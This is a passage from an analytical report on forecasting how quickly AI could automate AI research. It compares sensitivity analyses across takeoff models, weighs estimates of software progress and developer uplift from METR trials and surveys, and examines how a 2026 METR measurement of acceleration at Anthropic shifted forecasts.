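The models use different inputs, but the same two uncertainties repeatedly rank among those that move the forecasts most. One is how much additional effective compute AI needs to automate research. Davidson's training requirement and gap, the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, and Kwa's speed of automation all concern this. The other is how quickly software progress gets harder, which affects Davidson's returns to software research, Kwa's β, and the condition for an acceleration driven by research taste.

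This agreement is useful evidence, but it is limited because the models are related. Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Project's model, which takes many of its modelling choices from Davidson. If all three share a wrong assumption, the rankings might not reveal it.

An input may also move a date a lot without changing a decision. The funder in the earlier example prefers slow projects if AI will take at least five years to automate research, which now means no earlier than the end of 2031. If we treat the dates as certain for simplicity, moving full automation from 2043 to 2034 would not change the funder's choice, but moving it from 2034 to 2029, a shift about half as large, would reverse it.

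An input that ranks high may still be hard to measure. Time horizons become more expensive to measure as they grow, because evaluators have to design longer tasks and pay people to complete them for comparison. Kokotajlo worried in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that METR might have practically given up measuring them by 2027. Forecasters might then be unable to tell whether horizons were still growing exponentially or had begun to grow faster than that, at the time when the answer mattered most.

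The table compares the published analyses. GATE is included although it has no ranking.

| Model | Number of inputs | Method | Forecast | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, 2023 | many, of which Davidson ranks seven | change one input, hold the others fixed | time from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them | training requirement, then the gap in effective compute |
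| GATE, 2025 | more than 40 | switch on three optional features together | economic growth | no ranking |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 33 | change one input, hold the others fixed | date of the Automated Coder | whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 33 | basic sensitivity analysis | time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | how fast research taste improves |
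| Kwa's model, February 2026 | 8 | change one input, draw the others at random | year of 99% automation of AI research | β and the speed at which capability turns into automation |

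## How well is the current pace of software progress known?

Forecasters know today's pace only to within about a factor of five in either direction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Over three years, the low end would make software eight times as efficient and the high end 125,000 times. Kwa's model for METR starts from a single value, fivefold a year, and Kwa names measurement of this rate as one of the forecast's two key uncertainties.

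### Estimates from released models

Most estimates use each released model's training compute, its score on a capability test, and its release date. The simplest method is to pick a score and plot the least training compute any model had needed to reach it by each date. The slope of the line gives the yearly gain. But companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models over many years, so a line may depend on a handful of points. Epoch AI found that such lines occasionally give implausible gains, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

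The other method fits a statistical model to many systems at once. In 2024, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI applied it to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as Tadepalli reports. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year (range 1.8 to 6.3), and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still quotes two- to sixfold. The statistical model assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date, which is false. Ho concedes that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

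Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of 38 benchmarks on one scale and modelled each system's capability, C, as:

C = k × log(F) + b

Capability depends on training compute (F), the quality of the software (b), and how much capability rises with compute (k). Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The estimate of k comes from only 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same software and differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, so a year of better software was worth as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. Small differences in k change this figure a lot. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a gain of fourfold a year, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

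Software progress can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models. After restricting the data to open models to control for competition, and dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this is close to Epoch AI's 2024 figure and to Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of fourfold. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because prices reflect the cost of running a model, while the 2024 figure concerns training.

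The highest recent estimate is about 60-fold a year, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, looked only at models that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. A company catching up can copy a leader's methods or train on its outputs, so this rate may be much higher than the leader's own rate of progress.

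### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular innovations. They started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, then trained small models with and without individual innovations. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

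Much of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared designs in training runs of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain by extrapolating to the scale of 2023. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

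Measured efficiency can rise every year without new ideas, because an old invention can yield larger gains as companies train larger models. In a takeoff with fixed computing power, that part of the growth would stop. The evidence for this scale effect is still thin, since the largest experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than the models of 2023. Scale also can't explain why capabilities kept improving in 2025, when training compute grew little. Epoch AI thinks better training data explains that more easily, and suspects better data may account for most software progress.

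Tadepalli's model is sensitive to which estimate is right. One of its two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration is that efficiency grows faster than research staff, so the ratio of the two growth rates must exceed 1. The ratio is 1.36 with the estimate from prices, 1.15 with Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, 1.07 with an older estimate from image recognition, and 0.10 if only the gains that don't depend on scale count. Tadepalli gives the first estimate half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other three, which brings the ratio to 1.07, just above the threshold.

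Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether the acceleration happens, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The acceleration happens in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of the runs with the fastest fifth. The 45% is probably too low, because Tadepalli averaged the error margins of the four estimates without adding the disagreement between them, so the model's range for efficiency growth leaves out the lowest estimate.

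### Is progress already speeding up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration on four measures: Epoch AI's index of general capability, METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted the curves to early data, checked their predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

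On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

This is good evidence that progress in coding and maths sped up in 2024, but weak evidence of a feedback loop. AI automated very little research before 2025, and the new training methods explain the timing better. Those methods work best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

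A future acceleration might show up quickly. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method detected a doubling in the pace of capability gains within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has just doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a doubling.

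A single impressive model is weak evidence that software progress has sped up. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks luck or an unusually large training run is a more likely explanation than faster research.

### Trials with and without AI

Uplift is easier to test by experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

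METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, which correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04. The confidence intervals are 0.92 to 1.61 and 0.92 to 1.18, so both include 1, which would mean no effect.

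The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The true uplift is 1.28, but if the developer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most from the trial, the measured uplift is only 1.05.

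*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speed-up of about 6% overall, and 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. Even the higher estimate is far below a twofold speed-up, but no reanalysis can include tasks that developers never submitted. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable" and says the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

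### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Surveys give much higher figures. Anthropic's researchers reported a median uplift of 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an average of 4 with Mythos Preview, according to Todd. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2.

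AI's effect on speed differs from its effect on value because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 30 of them on core work that would have taken 45 hours by hand. The other 10 go to building dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand but are worth only 10 hours of core work. The week's output would have taken 145 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3.6, but it is worth 55 hours of core work done by hand, an uplift of 1.4.

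That can't explain the result of the 2025 trial, because developers chose their tasks before learning whether they could use AI. They misjudged how long the work took by about 40 percentage points. They believed the uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the true value. The same error would turn a true uplift of 2.7 into a reported 4, but nobody knows whether people who now use AI every day still make it.

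METR found other signs of exaggeration. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

In a May 2026 review, METR criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The staff surveys published with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so one answer changes the result by more than five percentage points. Anthropic's later survey on Mythos Preview had 130 respondents, which reduces random error but not a shared tendency to exaggerate.

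### Inferring uplift from code

Kwa (2026) starts from the amount of code instead of people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, the simplest model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

The estimate hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have shifted time away from coding, so each hour of coding must have become far more than eight times as productive. If it is a good substitute, they will have shifted time towards coding, and the productivity of each hour must have risen less. The two effects almost cancel, so the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2.

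The estimate depends more on other assumptions, such as how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. The same formula gives 1.9 if they spent 30% and 4.3 if they spent 70%. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In the 2025 trial, AI-assisted changes had roughly 1.8 times as many lines as unassisted ones, and correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

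Public code offers a weaker check. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

### From today's uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project's three-input model for the date of the Automated Coder comes down to one formula:

months = D × log₂((U′ − 1) / (U − 1))

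U is coding uplift today, U′ is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and D is the number of months it takes for uplift's excess over 1 to double. The table changes one of Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs at a time.

| Case | U | D | U′ | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 2 | 5 | 20 | 4.25 | 21 |
| Lower figure from METR's second trial | 1.04 | 5 | 20 | 8.9 | 44 |
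| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | 5 | 20 | 2.7 | 13 |
| Growth in Anthropic's surveys, adjusted | 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 4.25 | 15 |
| Growth in METR's survey | 2 | 6.9 | 20 | 4.25 | 29 |
| Threshold in the full AI Futures Model | 2 | 5 | 32 | 4.95 | 25 |

The 6.9 months comes from respondents to METR's survey, who put their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026.

Today's uplift is the input most worth measuring precisely for predicting the date. Varying it across its plausible range moves the date by up to 31 months, compared with 14 for the doubling time and four for the threshold. The date is most sensitive to uplift when uplift is close to 1, because only the amount above 1 affects the date. An uplift of 1.08 instead of 1.04 brings the date forward by five months, while 2.04 instead of 2 brings it forward by about a week.

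The 44-month figure is somewhat too long because the trial's tasks date from late 2025. If the excess has doubled every five months since then, about nine of the 44 months had passed by August 2026. Kokotajlo also treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. But even with the trial's higher figure of 1.2, the model gives 33 months, so today's uplift still matters most.

Changing one input at a time understates the overall uncertainty, since people who trust Anthropic's surveys will probably accept both the high uplift and the fast growth. Those two inputs together give nine months, while the lowest uplift and the slowest growth in the table give 61 months.

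Forecasts also depend on how uplift is defined. In Kwa's simplest calculation, coding is eight times as fast but the researcher's total output is only 2.83 times as large. The threshold of 20 refers to coding uplift. The model gives seven months with an input of 8 and 17 months with 2.83, so a study that measures the wrong kind of uplift could throw a forecast off by about ten months.

### What better studies could narrow

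Trials are best suited to measuring today's uplift. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more people would decline to take part.

Repeated surveys are better suited to measuring growth. If respondents always report twice the true excess, the level is wrong but the doubling time is right. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the people doing the work. It also wants to survey the same participants again.

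The table gives estimates of what four kinds of study could achieve. The first three rows are illustrative calculations using the formulas above. The fourth compares the range Ho and colleagues found across all three Llama families with the range from the first family alone.

| Study | Quantity | Range now | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial as precise as METR's with the 47 new developers, but without selection | uplift today, if the truth is 2 | 1.04 to 4 | 1.8 to 2.3 |
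| Two identical surveys a year apart that get the growth in the excess right to within 20% | doubling time, if the truth is 5 months | 3.5 to 6.9 months | 4.5 to 5.8 months |
| Records of how much time researchers spent coding before AI, accurate to 5 percentage points | researcher uplift inferred from code | 1.9 to 4.3 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| A reliable value of k from leading models trained with the same software | yearly gain in training efficiency | 1 to 50-fold | 2 to 10-fold |

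In the uplift model, the trial would cut the spread in the date from 31 months to about four, and the surveys would cut theirs from 14 months to about five. The time records might be the cheapest of the four, because a company could estimate past coding time from calendars and old project logs.

Results also go out of date quickly. METR's second trial was published about six months after it started, and if the excess doubles every five months, it more than doubles in that time. Forecasters who use such a trial have to project its result forward, so they also need a good estimate of the doubling time.

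## What did the 2026 measurement at Anthropic change?

In November 2026, a single measurement led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates for automated AI research about a year or more earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely with the help of AI. Less than three months earlier, the project's forecasters had thought such a pace very unlikely so soon.

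In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. It also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning evidence that changes early enough to serve as a warning.

METR's new assessment ran for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. It occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a person-year of work. METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

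Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try them. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put internal and public models on the same timeline.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9. It also makes it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

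### What METR found

The estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement, based partly on non-public evidence, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed.

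Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

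Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say where this affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

### From 1.9 to February 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Arithmetic gives about the same answer, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which brings the total to 1.72. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the AI Futures Project's most aggressive, had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

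The figure is less certain than it looks. If the true overall acceleration were 1.4 and AI caused only half the increase, AI's contribution would be 1.2. If the acceleration were at the top of METR's confidence interval and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be 2.4.

The forecasters used several simple methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, along with their full model.

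| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software progress alone can sustain an acceleration | 2027 |
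| Full model, keeping runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first method assumes that automation causes no further acceleration. A reader who doubts that AI caused the recent speed-up could still accept a date in 2027, as long as the faster pace continues. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use much of the same information about one company.

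The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows automation to speed up progress further. In addition, AI usually has better research taste in the runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 than the simple extrapolation assumes. In the median matching run, AI has the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026.

### Why another observation delayed the date

Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only runs in which the acceleration due to AI was 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. This moved the forecast later, because runs selected only for reaching 1.7 in November typically had the acceleration growing faster than it did between those two measurements.

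To illustrate the effect, the following table shows when progress would reach five times its historical speed if the excess over 1 kept doubling at the rate it did between May and November.

| Acceleration in May 2026 | Acceleration in November 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Acceleration reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.7 | 1.6 months | March 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | July 2027 |
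| 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 months | mid-2028 |

The same logic explains the two dates for uplift per index point. The forecasters get December 2027 if Anthropic's self-reported uplift is accurate, but July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has happened since.

The episode also shows that filtering is less reliable when the observation is very surprising. If a model usually produces little acceleration, the runs that reach 1.7 will mainly be ones with unusual combinations of inputs, such as those that make growth explosive. If the model is missing some ordinary reason for the acceleration, the runs that remain will match November's figure for the wrong reason and predict the future badly. The May estimate helped by removing runs with an implausible history.

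A steady doubling is only an assumption. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, dprkay (2026) notes that heavy users of AI among OpenAI's researchers doubled their spending on it in about five weeks, reaching $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost were a tenth of that, spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't check whether it covered such costs.

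### Why did the model get it wrong?

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's input values and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. The first candidate they list concerns coding by AI close to the level of an Automated Coder. A model could be wrong there if AI that does nearly all the coding speeds up research much more than the equations allow.

The right response depends on the kind of error. If the range for an input was too narrow, forecasters can widen it and run the model again. If an equation was wrong, widening the range would let the model fit the new measurement, but its forecasts would still be poor. The measurement may also be too high, in which case adjusting the model to fit it would make the model worse. One measurement can't distinguish between these possibilities, but a series could, since each possibility implies a different path.

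### How much faster must researchers be working?

Cotra estimates the labour uplift behind the acceleration by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress.

If training compute grows no faster than before, all the extra growth in effective compute has to come from software. If software normally supplies half the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, it has to grow three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If it supplies two-thirds, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the required increase at about 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

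Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for improving software, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Labour then has to grow by the square of the increase in software growth, or about four- to ninefold. The required uplift depends heavily on the square-root assumption and would be larger with a smaller labour exponent.

The next table applies Cotra's method to different estimates of the overall acceleration. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the increase and that, without AI, software would grow fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold.

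| Overall acceleration | Acceleration due to AI | Required increase in software growth | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.5 times | 2.3 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.1 times | 4.6 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 2.4 | 3.3 times | 11 |

Kwa's estimate from the amount of code, which put researcher uplift at about 2.5 in the second quarter of 2026, gives a rough check. If the excess over 1 doubled in the following five months, as Kokotajlo guesses for coding uplift, researcher uplift would have reached about 4 by October, close to the middle row.

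But these figures apply only at the start of the acceleration, because the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace as discoveries get harder. Cotra suggests the uplift might now be about 10, though it could be much higher or lower.

The growth equation shows how quickly this effect could build up. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and software that used to improve fivefold a year now improves 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The uplift needed rises from 6.25 at first to 11 after three months and 21 after six. Cotra's estimate of 10 therefore depends on both how large the acceleration is and how long AI has been causing it.

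Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of about 12 in October, which Cotra considers surprisingly close. The figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. If respondents exaggerated as much as the developers in METR's 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 8.

An uplift of 10 is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra compares it to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

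### Reasons for doubt

The index measures success on tasks with clear answers, which companies can train models to do. If Anthropic began training more heavily on such tasks after October 2025, the index would rise faster without an equal increase in research ability. Benchmark designers also respond to new models by adding harder tasks. dprkay suggests that this might make the index tend to follow a straight line, so a change in slope might partly reflect how people build benchmarks.

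A slow period before October 2025 would also make later progress look like a larger acceleration. This could help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Even perfect data on Anthropic's recent models would not fix this, because the baseline comes from the earlier period.

dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos Preview, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not necessarily against a jump combined with faster growth. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than the earlier Opus models, so an unusually big training run might explain the jump. METR's statement about training compute may mean only that compute did not begin to grow faster, which wouldn't rule out one exceptional run.

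Some of the progress may also come from smaller models catching up with larger ones. In one of dprkay's charts, the scores of models other than Mythos rose by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Smaller models can learn from the outputs of larger ones, but they can't keep improving at this rate once they have caught up. dprkay still thinks METR is probably right that the acceleration is now about 2, but suspects it was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

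Other inputs changed at the same time. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned hiring as a main cause. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. METR's 80% figure is a subjective estimate from people who saw this evidence, and readers cannot reproduce it.

Anthropic had conflicting reasons to care about the result. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. Faster progress might please investors, but it would also bring Anthropic closer to the threshold in its safety policy. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, which reduces the worry that Anthropic's interests influenced the result, although Anthropic controlled what METR could see and publish.

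These objections weaken the case for an acceleration as high as 2 more than they weaken the case for any acceleration at all. Every alternative estimate METR reported was above 1, and so were the slopes that dprkay fitted. There is much less public evidence for the share of the acceleration due to AI, and the forecasts of rapid further acceleration depend on that share.

### How surprised should the forecasters have been?

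A forecaster whose distribution is correct will occasionally see an outcome they gave a 4% chance, but such outcomes are more likely if the distribution was too narrow. Suppose the forecasters had thought there was a one-in-five chance that their distribution was too narrow and that the right one gave a 19% chance to an acceleration above 1.7. If the acceleration really is that large, the chance that their distribution was too narrow rises to 54%.

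Other people were less surprised. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, and notes that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's finding was therefore more informative to some people than to others, partly because they had given different weight to what AI companies were already saying.

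Narrow distributions can make a useful study look almost worthless. For example, suppose a government would gain from restricting AI development if the acceleration due to AI is above 1.7 and lose if it is below, in proportion to the distance from 1.7. Its best guess is 1.2, so without more information it would not restrict development. It can commission a study whose error has a standard deviation of 0.4. The table shows the value of this study under two normal distributions for the acceleration, one twice as wide as the other.

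| | Narrow distribution | Distribution twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the true acceleration is above 1.7 | 4% | 19% |
| Best guess after the study reports 1.7 | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Lowest result that would justify restrictions | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Chance of a result that high | 0.1% | 14% |
| Value of the study, relative to the first column | 1 | about 560 |

The study is worth so much more under the wider distribution because someone with a narrow distribution largely dismisses surprising results as errors. Learning the true acceleration exactly would be only about 13 times as valuable under the wider distribution as under the narrow one. Overconfidence can therefore change the calculated value of an imperfect study far more than that of perfect information.

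The table also shows that a forecaster who trusted the narrow distribution should have moved only about a third of the way towards 1.7. An analyst who keeps only the runs that match 1.7 treats the measurement as exact. A forecaster can justify moving all the way to 1.7 by doubting the narrow distribution, but should then also doubt any information values calculated from it.

An analyst who had calculated these values in August would probably have undervalued measuring today's acceleration. The ranking of other inputs would have been unreliable too, because their values came from the same runs. Analysts can guard against this by including the possibility that the model is wrong. For example, if a distribution with a 4% chance of an acceleration above 1.7 gets 80% of the weight and one with a 19% chance gets the other 20%, the combined chance is 7%. The result would still have been surprising,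 but the extra weight on large accelerations would have made the study look more worthwhile.

Forecasters could also check how far their dates have moved. Corrections pushed Lifland's median for a superhuman coder back by more than two years, and the new measurement then brought the group's forecasts forward. Repeated large changes in either direction are a reason to use wider ranges, even when nobody knows which input is wrong.

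Overconfidence can make information look either more or less valuable than it is. A government may overvalue further research if it has wrongly settled on a probability close to the point where it would change its mind. For takeoff, however, the usual danger is that forecasters undervalue research because they give almost no weight to the fast cases in which a government would act differently.

### Changed forecasts and changed choices

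The clearest effect of METR's assessment was on forecasts. Before it, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The assessment was the largest influence on these forecasts, but not the only one.

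Before this finding, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called an uplift of 4 very unlikely, but said that believing in one would radically shorten its forecasts. The essay defines an uplift of 4 as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having technical staff who did everything four times as fast without them. METR did not measure this directly, but Cotra's reasoning suggests that the uplift may now be at least that large.

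Decisions that the measurement changed are harder to find. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. Their recommendation could influence governments, but it is not a decision to pause. Amodei called for slower progress on September 12, while METR was still collecting evidence, so the published result can't have prompted his call.

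Anthropic may have learned less from the result than outsiders did. Its private estimate was already just below 2, and Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. An outside assessment could still matter to the company if it made the estimate harder to ignore.

If the funder in the earlier example had relied on Kwa's median of about 2032, it would have thought there was a roughly even chance of having five years, and would have preferred slow projects. Accepting the new forecasts would probably make it switch to quick ones. A funder who already agreed with Kokotajlo might have preferred quick projects anyway, so it would update its forecast without changing its grants.

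If the February 2027 median is right, a government has about three months from publication to act. That is not enough time for a law that takes a year to pass, but the government could still use powers it already has. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and anything else the company knows. Legislators could then examine the withheld evidence without waiting for another study, and would be better able to judge whether the acceleration is due to AI.

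## Can research labour replace experiment compute?

METR measured the acceleration at a company whose computing power was still growing. In a takeoff driven by software, labour would grow much faster than the computing power available for testing ideas. Progress could keep speeding up only if extra labour made up for the shortage of experiments. That depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute.

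### The ceiling set by compute

Economists usually combine the two inputs in a constant-elasticity production function:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. If we set K and L to 1 today, γ is also today's output elasticity of compute, so the formula contains both elasticities. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

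When σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of γ^(σ/(σ−1)), which only more compute can raise. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

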